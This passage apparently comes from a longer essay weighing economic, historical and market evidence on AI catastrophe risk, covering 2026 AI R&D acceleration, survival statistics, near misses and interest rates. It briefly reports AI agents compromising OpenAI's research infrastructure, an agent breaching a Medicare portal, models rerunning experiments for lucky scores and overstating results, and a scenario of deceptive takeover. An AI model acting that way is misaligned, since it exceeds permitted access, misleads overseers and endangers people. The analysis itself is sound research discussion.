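Jones expects slow growth but still sees danger in AI. In a June podcast from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AI able to match the best software engineers was either already here or less than five years away, and that attacks on the electric grid and the financial system were therefore things "we definitely have to worry about". He also worried about building a superintelligence more powerful than people. He was optimistic overall, provided humanity gets through these dangers.

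Output can also lag behind ability for more ordinary reasons. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. An economist could fairly take this as evidence that impressive test results don't translate into useful work. The lag also means that anyone who waits for growth statistics to show that AI has become powerful may find out late.

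### When AI does the research that improves AI

The main argument for a sudden jump is that AI could do the research that improves AI. Better AI would speed up the research, which would produce still better AI, and so on. The resulting rapid acceleration is called an intelligence explosion. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

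A loop of this kind doesn't have to accelerate. Discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress speeds up only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about four and a half years, and the last takes under two months. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer, the same improvement takes 33 years.

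Jones writes the condition for the whole economy as an equation. If machines do all the research, the stock of ideas $A$ grows according to

$$\dot A = K A^{\phi}$$

where $\dot A$ is the number of new ideas per year, $K$ is the amount of machinery, and $\phi$ measures whether past ideas make new ones easier to find (positive) or harder (negative). A richer economy can afford more machines, so suppose $K$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate $\dot A/A$ is then proportional to $A^{\phi}$, and if $\phi$ is above zero it keeps rising. Human researchers don't have this effect, because a bigger stock of ideas doesn't produce more people in the way it produces more machines.

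In Jones and Tonetti's fuller model, growth can explode even though the model assumes that ideas get much harder to find, because new ideas also make machines more productive. They summarise this feedback with a number, $\Phi$, which is roughly the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output, and the research it pays for, rises by 1%. If $\Phi$ is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last and growth explodes. $\Phi$ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, fairly small errors in the inputs could make growth explode in the slow simulation too, though the model still puts most of the acceleration far in the future.

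AI research may have fewer bottlenecks than the economy as a whole. A laboratory that writes and tests software doesn't have to wait for concrete to set or for a hospital to retrain its nurses. But it does need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and someone has to choose which ones are worth running. If AI did 80% of the work instantly while the other 20% took as long as ever, research would go only five times as fast. So whether there will be an intelligence explosion depends largely on how hard the last few research tasks are to automate, and we can't infer much about that from the history of US growth.

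### The evidence from autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful, so *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) is too generous in calling it three days of research output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

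A follow-up in November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), gave a better measure. It estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

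In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so it badly needed an outside check.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment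 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI instead doubled the pace of research only once, laboratories would make two years of progress every year, which would be disruptive but wouldn't be an explosion. An explosion requires the extra progress to keep raising the pace. METR's estimate is good evidence that this feedback loop has started, but much weaker evidence that the feedback is above the threshold for an explosion.

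The best evidence against an imminent explosion in AI progress is that AI still seems poor at coming up with good research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which two leading models tried to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The experiment compared their results with a method human researchers had recently published, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen this method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

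Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the benefit of automation. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still didn't match it. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the result could soon be out of date.

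Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet the length of the tasks that models could complete was still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that models are improving fast and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder when success means choosing a research direction that produces useful results two years later.

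*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents lack creativity and judgment, and suggests that even if they acquire both, limited computing power or the need for real-world data could slow progress. There could also be bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because they aren't slowing progress yet.

These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because Epoch tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone, while METR estimated how much faster people and AI were working together. A laboratory can double its speed with AI assistants that never have an original idea, as long as its people have enough ideas. But it's hard to see how the pace could keep multiplying unless AI took over coming up with ideas as well.

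Forecasters who look at this evidence still disagree widely. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so this forecast shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the acceleration at Anthropic.

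In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That estimate is high for a relative sceptic, and anyone who accepts it can't dismiss a sudden jump just because gradual progress is more likely.

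### Would people still have time to learn from failures?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of the effects. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. Their view keeps the economists' point about slow adoption but drops any suggestion that AI itself will improve slowly. But institutions can control the pace only of things that need their cooperation. A hospital can take ten years to adopt an AI system, but that delay won't stop someone else from using one to attack it.

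In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which provided a small test of how institutions react. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Optimists count on this sort of learning from smaller failures, and in this case it happened quickly. Early in August, OpenAI put further limits on its most advanced models, and the computing power they used in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally flow to other uses.

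A two-week pause to investigate is reasonable when a new generation of models takes many months to arrive. If AI shortened that interval to a few weeks, the next generation might already be running before the investigation ended. Problems like this led LEAP's experts to see more risk in rapid progress. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the acceleration to call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

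## Does the past record of technology show that AI is unlikely to destroy us?

Optimists about AI often argue that technology has made people richer, healthier and longer-lived, that predictions of doom have repeatedly failed, and that societies have usually fixed the harms new inventions caused. They conclude that AI will probably follow the same pattern, and that anyone who expects it to end humanity needs much better evidence than a frightening scenario.

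### Two centuries of progress

The gains are enormous. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Our World in Data's *Child mortality* reports that about 43% of children died young in 1800, and 22.5% still did in 1950. By 2024, only 3.7% died before the age of five, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026). Average income rose about sevenfold, from $2,021 a year in 1900 to $14,574 in 2016, at 2011 prices. Those estimates come from the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, as cited in *Global income is rising* by HumanProgress, a website that promotes the optimistic view of history.

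Inventions alone didn't produce these gains. WHO credits the fall in child deaths since 1990 to immunisation, better nutrition and skilled care at birth, which need clinics and competent governments as well as vaccines. Progress isn't automatic either, since child mortality has fallen less than half as fast since 2015 as between 2000 and 2015.

Life expectancy has also dropped sharply at times since the Second World War. Our World in Data lists China's famine during the Great Leap Forward, HIV/AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa and COVID-19 among the causes. World life expectancy recovered each time, and optimists can reasonably take this as a sign that humanity's setbacks tend to be temporary.

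### Malthus, Ehrlich and other failed prophets

In 1798 Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued that population grows by multiplication if nothing checks it, while the food supply grows only by addition, so hunger and disease would keep pushing most people back into poverty. About a billion people were alive then. The world population is now 8.3 billion, according to *All countries* by the French demographic institute INED.

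Malthus is an awkward example for optimists, though, because he was right about the past. For centuries before he published in 1798, better harvests had mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. That record stopped being a good guide at about the time he extrapolated from it, because industrial technology changed the process behind it. His mistake is a reason to doubt pessimism, but also a reason not to trust a trend just because it is old.

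The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The actual famines were far smaller, partly because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five prices fell after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

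Simon reasoned that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices encourage people to find new supplies, use less and invent substitutes. He was probably lucky with the dates of the bet. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran it over other ten-year periods in *Luck or skill?* (2010) and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. More importantly, Simon's mechanism works on shortages that develop slowly enough for people to react, so it offers no protection against a sudden catastrophe.

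People who were certain of disaster by 1980 were wrong, and they deserve less trust. The absence of a disaster counts less against someone who put the risk at one in five, because they thought there was a four in five chance it wouldn't happen. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worries about AI, responded to what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument in a 2024 post, noting that people have also worried about plenty of things that did happen. Past false alarms therefore show only that a warning can be wrong.

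If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it as correct. A list of failed predictions, however long, therefore gives us hardly more information than the fact that humanity still exists.

### Fixing harms as they appear

Some predictions fail because people act on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to phase out the gases in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Optimists can fairly credit human institutions for this, but the people who raised the alarm also deserve credit.

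Leaded petrol took much longer to phase out. It went on sale in 1923, and workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Countries could still correct the mistake after 98 years because lead harmed people without destroying whole societies. Learning from mistakes works well for harms of that kind, but it can't work for a mistake that kills everyone.

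### Pinker against Alexander

The best-known recent public debate over this outlook was between Alexander and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist. Neither is an economist, but Pinker's optimism resembles that of many sceptical economists. His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) documents the long improvement in health, wealth and safety. It also argues that engineers would test an AI before giving it much power, as they do with other machines.

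Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on 20 September 2026, after some of Pinker's social media posts annoyed him. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI makes paperclips out of human bodies.

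Pinker's letter also made four arguments. In the first, he says people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This supports the argument from history indirectly, because an AI with uneven abilities that has to wait for experiments would resemble earlier technologies, which gave people time to adjust.

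Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case needs only the ordinary sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and later models will be more intelligent still. Progress will presumably level off somewhere, but he sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below the human level. He added that abilities tend to rise together. The AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and psychologists have found a similar general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and birds.

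Alexander also used Pinker's past predictions about AI against him. In 2022 they had argued about why early GPT models couldn't add one trophy to two trophies, and Pinker guessed that making the models bigger wouldn't fix this sort of failure. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander could point to an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

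This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses AI warnings because earlier doomsayers were wrong, since people who doubted AI's progress also have a poor record. But it doesn't address what a very capable AI would try to do. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker after the exchange, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Alexander was right about trophies, but that doesn't help him much with this question.

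Pinker's second reply, published in November, opens with the scenario "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote. Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that in one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker observes that 2027 is only weeks away, but the scenario places the deaths in 2030, so nobody can check that part yet.

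The scenario is relevant to the argument from history because the record would look better than ever until the last few months, with life expectancy and incomes at their highest. An optimist could fairly object that if a dangerous AI would behave well until it was ready to strike, good behaviour can't reassure a worried person, and it is hard to see what everyday experience could.

Alexander and Pinker are closer in their practical views than the tone of their letters suggests. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, with no deadline, and Pinker plainly thinks this is far too high. But *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, says they agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

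### What 81 years of survival can prove

We can put a number on how reassuring survival is. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons brought the destruction of civilization within human reach, or at least close to it, and 81 years have passed since then. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance of surviving the whole period was $(1-h)^{81}$. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it gave the evidence less than a 5% chance of turning out as it did, so the highest hazard rate that survives this test satisfies

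$$(1-h)^{81} = 0.05, \qquad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/81} \approx 0.036$$

The record therefore rules out only hazard rates above about 3.6% a year. This limit is very weak, because at that rate humanity would have about a 2.5% chance of lasting a century.

| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.6% |
| 3.6% a year | 5% |
| 1% a year | 44% |
| 0.1% a year | 92% |
| 0.01% a year | 99% |

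If the risk had been 1% a year, we would still have had a 44% chance of surviving this long. To rule out even a 0.1% annual risk by the same test, we would have to survive for almost 3,000 years.

Evidence can shift an opinion without ruling anything out. Suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the hazard rate was 1% or 0.01% a year. Survival until now was about 2.2 times as likely at the lower rate, so they should raise their probability for that rate from 50% to 69%. That still leaves a 31% chance that the hazard rate is 1%, a hundred times the lower rate.

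The sum treats all the years as equally dangerous, which they can't have been. It also covers the technologies that existed at the time, and for most of the period there was no AI worth worrying about. If we start counting at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, four years of survival rule out only hazard rates above about 53% a year. (Humans had also survived for some 300,000 years before 1945, but that is evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids.)

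### Would anyone be left to notice?

Every civilization that examines its own history will find that it has survived, because one that had died out could not look. Philosophers call this observer selection. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it makes people underestimate the deadliest risks. The "shadow" is the set of disasters that people cannot find in their own past, because nobody would have survived to look for them.

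Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. The catastrophe misses 500 planets and hits the other 500, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with historians. Only 50 of them, or 9%, will find a catastrophe in the records, although the true chance was 50%. If $P$ is the chance of the catastrophe and $Q$ is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

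$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

As $Q$ approaches zero, so does this share. The deadlier the catastrophe, the cleaner the historical record.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that this biases estimates from history. The same planets illustrate one possible reason for rejecting it. Humanity has one planet with a clean record and wants to know whether $P$ is high or low. A planet has a 50% chance of ending up with people and a clean record if $P$ is 50%, and a 95% chance if $P$ is 5%. These figures are the same whether the catastrophe would have killed everyone or nobody, because $Q$ makes a difference only on planets that the catastrophe hit. A clean record is therefore ordinary evidence of safety and needs no special correction.

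The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad supports the same conclusion. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but would still be wrong to conclude that the survival needs no explanation. The marksmen probably meant to miss. A defender of the anthropic shadow can insist that people who could only have found themselves alive learn nothing from finding that they are, and philosophers still disagree about the general principle.

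The critics seem to be right about this case, but that doesn't help optimists much. Even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, it supports only the weak limit of 3.6% a year, and if it doesn't, the record is even weaker evidence.

### Nuclear near misses

Near misses contain information that a simple count of years leaves out. Here are four of the best known:

- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.
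- **November 1979.** A training exercise got into the live computers of the American air defence command, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found nothing.
- **September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm.
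- **January 1995.** Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin before they worked out that it was harmless.

Humanity may have been lucky to escape nuclear war in these four incidents. If each had a 30% chance of starting one, the chance of escaping all four was only 24%. If so, the world took a terrible risk, and the years of peace since 1945 are little evidence of how safe it was.

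The other reading is that the safeguards worked. Several layers of checks lay between a false alarm and a launch, and leaders on both sides badly wanted to avoid a war. If each of the four incidents had only a 1% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was about 96%, and none came close to causing one. People also learned from some of the incidents. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis.

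The details suggest that both resilience and luck played a part. In 1979 the officers checked the warning against other sensors, which were there for that purpose. Luck seems to have mattered more in 1962, when Arkhipov could have been on a different submarine. Petrov's case is harder to classify because he trusted his own judgement over the equipment's warning, but he couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Nobody can rerun these incidents with different people on duty, so any estimate of how likely each was to lead to nuclear war is a guess.

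Even a nuclear war would probably have left survivors. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year, and one such war in a hundred led to extinction, the chance of extinction would have been only 0.01% a year. Nuclear near misses are therefore much better evidence about global catastrophe than about extinction.

### Beneficial on average, but never fatal?

The graphs of income and life expectancy show that technology has been beneficial on average, but that does not mean it is never fatal.

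Suppose a civilization makes 100 major inventions, and each raises incomes by 2%. Together they raise incomes about sevenfold, which is roughly what happened in the world between 1900 and 2016. Suppose each invention also carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. Out of 1,000 such civilizations, about 366 would still exist, and economists in each could draw the same graph of rising incomes. Their survival would be modest evidence against a risk as high as 1%, but the graph would be no evidence at all, because it would look the same if the inventions had been perfectly safe.

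So optimists can't strengthen the case that extinction is unlikely by citing more examples like vaccines, cheap lighting and plentiful food. Those examples are very good reasons to want more technology, and they make it likely that most future inventions will be worth having.

### Does AI belong with earlier technologies?

If we count inventions instead of years, the risk estimate depends heavily on which inventions we compare AI with. After 100 inventions without an extinction, the usual 5% significance test rules out only risks above 3% per invention. A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next invention causes extinction at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ safe ones, or about 1% here. But a list of 100 would include inventions like the bicycle that could not cause extinction. If we keep only those that could conceivably kill everyone, perhaps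 three including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the test rules out only risks above 63%, and Laplace's rule gives 20%.

Neither percentage is a credible estimate for AI. The rule uses no information about how AI works, and its result depends almost entirely on which list is chosen.

The case for treating AI as one more technology is that people design, sell and regulate it. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, calls AI "roughly a normal science", dangerous as physics and biology are but perhaps more so, and concludes that people should manage its risks in similar ways. This is a sensible starting point, but it isn't especially comforting, because physics led to the hydrogen bomb and biology could lead to an engineered plague.

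The main reason to treat AI as a special case is that it can act on its own. Earlier technologies, such as leaded petrol and nuclear missiles, had no goals and did not adapt when people tried to limit their harms. An AI agent with a goal might look for ways around whatever was stopping it. Bacteria are the closest comparison among older dangers, because they evolve resistance to drugs. Medicine has kept ahead of them so far, though not comfortably, and an AI agent, unlike bacteria, could also read the research on how to stop it.

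People already disagree about one small, real example. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, September 2026) discusses how an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Korman treats the breach as a mundane security problem, and thinks AI companies make such problems worse by worrying about a future machine god. He may well be right about how to protect Medicare. But a technology that breaks into computers during its work is unusual even if the damage is ordinary, and someone worried about AI could count the breach as a near miss.

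According to Robbins, Pinker answers fears about independent AI with the familiar argument that AI relies on people for its chips and electricity. Alexander expects people to hand over control of these supplies themselves. Earlier technologies partly support both men, because people have kept control of every machine so far but have also delegated more and more to machines whenever it was cheaper.

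Some people who fear AI prefer to compare it to the arrival of a more capable species rather than to earlier technologies. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, though researchers still argue about how much humans were to blame. That precedent is grim, but the comparison is loose. AI developers design their systems, train them to be helpful and test them before release, and Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans. How much those differences reduce the risk depends on how well the training and testing work, and we can't learn that from two centuries of rising incomes.

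## Do market prices show that investors expect no catastrophe?

The price of a share or a bond depends on what buyers expect to happen. If AI had a good chance of killing everyone within ten or twenty years, some investors would presumably have noticed, and prices would reflect their fears. Markets show no obvious sign of this, so some economists conclude that people with money at stake don't believe in the danger.

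### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen says that people who expect an AI disaster should bet on falling markets, and that hardly any of them do. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, an October 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen described an informal debate in which people worried about AI insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would be good at deception. He replied that they were in effect predicting that years of further evidence would persuade no more investors, which he took as a sign that their argument was weak.

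Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026 with more specific advice. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far "out of the money" put options and investing the rest of one's savings as usual. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a fund trades at $100, the right to sell it for $60 is cheap because nobody would use it today, but it pays $40 if the fund falls to $20.

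The obvious reply is that nobody can spend the winnings after extinction. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios have damaging early stages, when markets would crash while people were still alive to collect. His answer is reasonable for a series of AI attacks on power grids and banks, but it doesn't work for the scenario "AI 2027", in which the economy booms until an apparently helpful AI kills almost everyone. With no earlier crash, the options would expire worthless every year until then.

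Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also expect an economic boom first. Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but has a smaller chance of killing everyone, so betting against the market would usually lose money. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that people worried about AI safety gave him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia. He argues that, to an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view looks so much like ordinary optimism about AI.

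This also weakens Cowen's point about persuasion. The warnings have reached far more people since 2024, but share prices needn't fall if the people they persuaded also expect a boom.

Whether the options are a good buy depends on their price. Suppose the one in the example costs $1 a year. It breaks even on average if each year has a 2.5% chance of a crash that deep which people survive long enough to collect on. Someone who sees a 1% annual risk of extinction, and expects a visible crash beforehand in half of those cases, would expect to get back only 20 cents for each dollar spent. Insurance can still be worth buying at a loss because money is usually more valuable in a crisis, but that is much less true if everyone has six months to live. A person who can't say when the danger will come might also pay $10,000 a year for twenty years, a total of $200,000. So a worried person can have good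 reasons to refuse Cowen's advice, though these reasons are weaker for someone who expects a long and visible decline.

### Why boom and doom should both raise interest rates

A stronger test uses market prices, which all investors set together, so it doesn't depend on what worried people do with their own savings. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) examines long-term real interest rates, the return on long-term loans after inflation. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless while a boom might make them more valuable, and the two expectations could cancel out.

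People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be rich. If people save less and want to borrow more, lenders can charge more, so both expectations should push real interest rates up.

We can derive the rule from one person's decision about whether to save a little extra. Let $c_0$ be what they consume this year and $c_1$ what they will consume next year. Saving one unit costs them $u'(c_0)$, the utility of a bit more consumption now. Next year they get back $1+r$, where $r$ is the real interest rate. They can enjoy it only if humanity survives, which has probability $1-h$, where $h$ is the hazard rate for extinction. They also care slightly less about next year than about this one, at a rate $\rho$ called time preference. If saving a little more and saving a little less are equally attractive, then

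$$u'(c_0) = (1+r)\,\frac{1-h}{1+\rho}\,u'(c_1)$$

Economists usually assume that $u'(c) = c^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ (gamma) is risk aversion, the number that says how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows at the rate $g$, this becomes

$$1+r = \frac{(1+\rho)(1+g)^{\gamma}}{1-h}$$

and when the rates are small, that is roughly

$$r = \rho + h + \gamma g$$

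The extinction hazard is added directly to the interest rate, while growth is first multiplied by $\gamma$. Economists usually set $\gamma$ between about 0.5 and 5. The table uses the approximate rule with time preference at 1%.

| What investors expect | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 10% chance of extinction over ten years | 4% | 6% |
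| 10% growth, no risk of extinction | 11% | 21% |

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the ten-year interest rate, while annual growth of 10% instead of 2% adds eight or sixteen points.

Smaller or more distant dangers barely affect interest rates. If the same 10% risk falls entirely in the next ten years, it adds only about 0.35 points to the annual rate on a thirty-year bond. The median expert in the LEAP survey saw a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Even if any such catastrophe meant extinction, that risk would add less than 0.1 points. Bond yields can move that much in a day, as the 30-year yield did when it fell 0.10 points on 15 October (Yardeni 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). We therefore can't tell from interest rates whether investors' p(doom) is 0.1% or 3%, a range that covers much of the disagreement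 between superforecasters and AI experts.

### What bond prices seemed to rule out

In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put actual AI forecasts into a fuller version of this rule. They assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI as important as the Industrial Revolution, had a 2% chance of arriving each year at first and a 4% chance later. They also assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance that everyone died and an 85% chance that growth jumped to 30% a year.

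Their model predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI had no chance of arriving. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Simple models like this tend to predict rates that are too high anyway, so the three-point difference from AI is more informative than the level. An even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 points. The economists concluded that investors were giving very little weight to its arrival within ten years.

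The interest rate the model predicts depends very little on whether AI kills everyone. Raising the probability of extinction from 0% to 100%, if transformative AI arrives, moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An investor who is sure that advanced AI will be wonderful should therefore want almost the same interest rate as one who is sure that it will be fatal. Low rates are evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but they don't show that investors would expect to survive it. This supports economists whose low p(doom) depends on gradual progress, but not people who accept that powerful AI is coming soon and hope it will be friendly.

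The historical evidence linking real interest rates to growth is much better than the evidence linking them to extinction risk. Chow and his co-authors compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades and the periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than appear in the graphs. The 2023 paper added surveys of growth and inflation forecasts from 89 countries and again found that real rates rise with expected growth. A 2026 version has similar results across countries, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026).

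The economists found almost no direct evidence about extinction risk, so they relied on evidence of how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. This evidence makes it plausible that people save less if they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show that bond markets can be used to measure the risk of everyone dying at once.

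### Why have real rates risen?

Long-term real rates are now much higher than when the test first appeared. The 30-year real rate averaged −0.44% in November 2021 and 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, puts it at 3.02% on 20 August and about 2.95% on 24 September. The ordinary 10-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, fell from 5.10% in mid-October to 4.85% in late November (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration*, 2026), so the real rate has probably slipped a little since September.

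The real rate is now about two points higher than in 2017 and 2018. In the economists' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the rate by 1.1 points, and a 45% chance raises it by about three. If AI explained the whole increase, investors would now be taking the prospect of transformative AI quite seriously.

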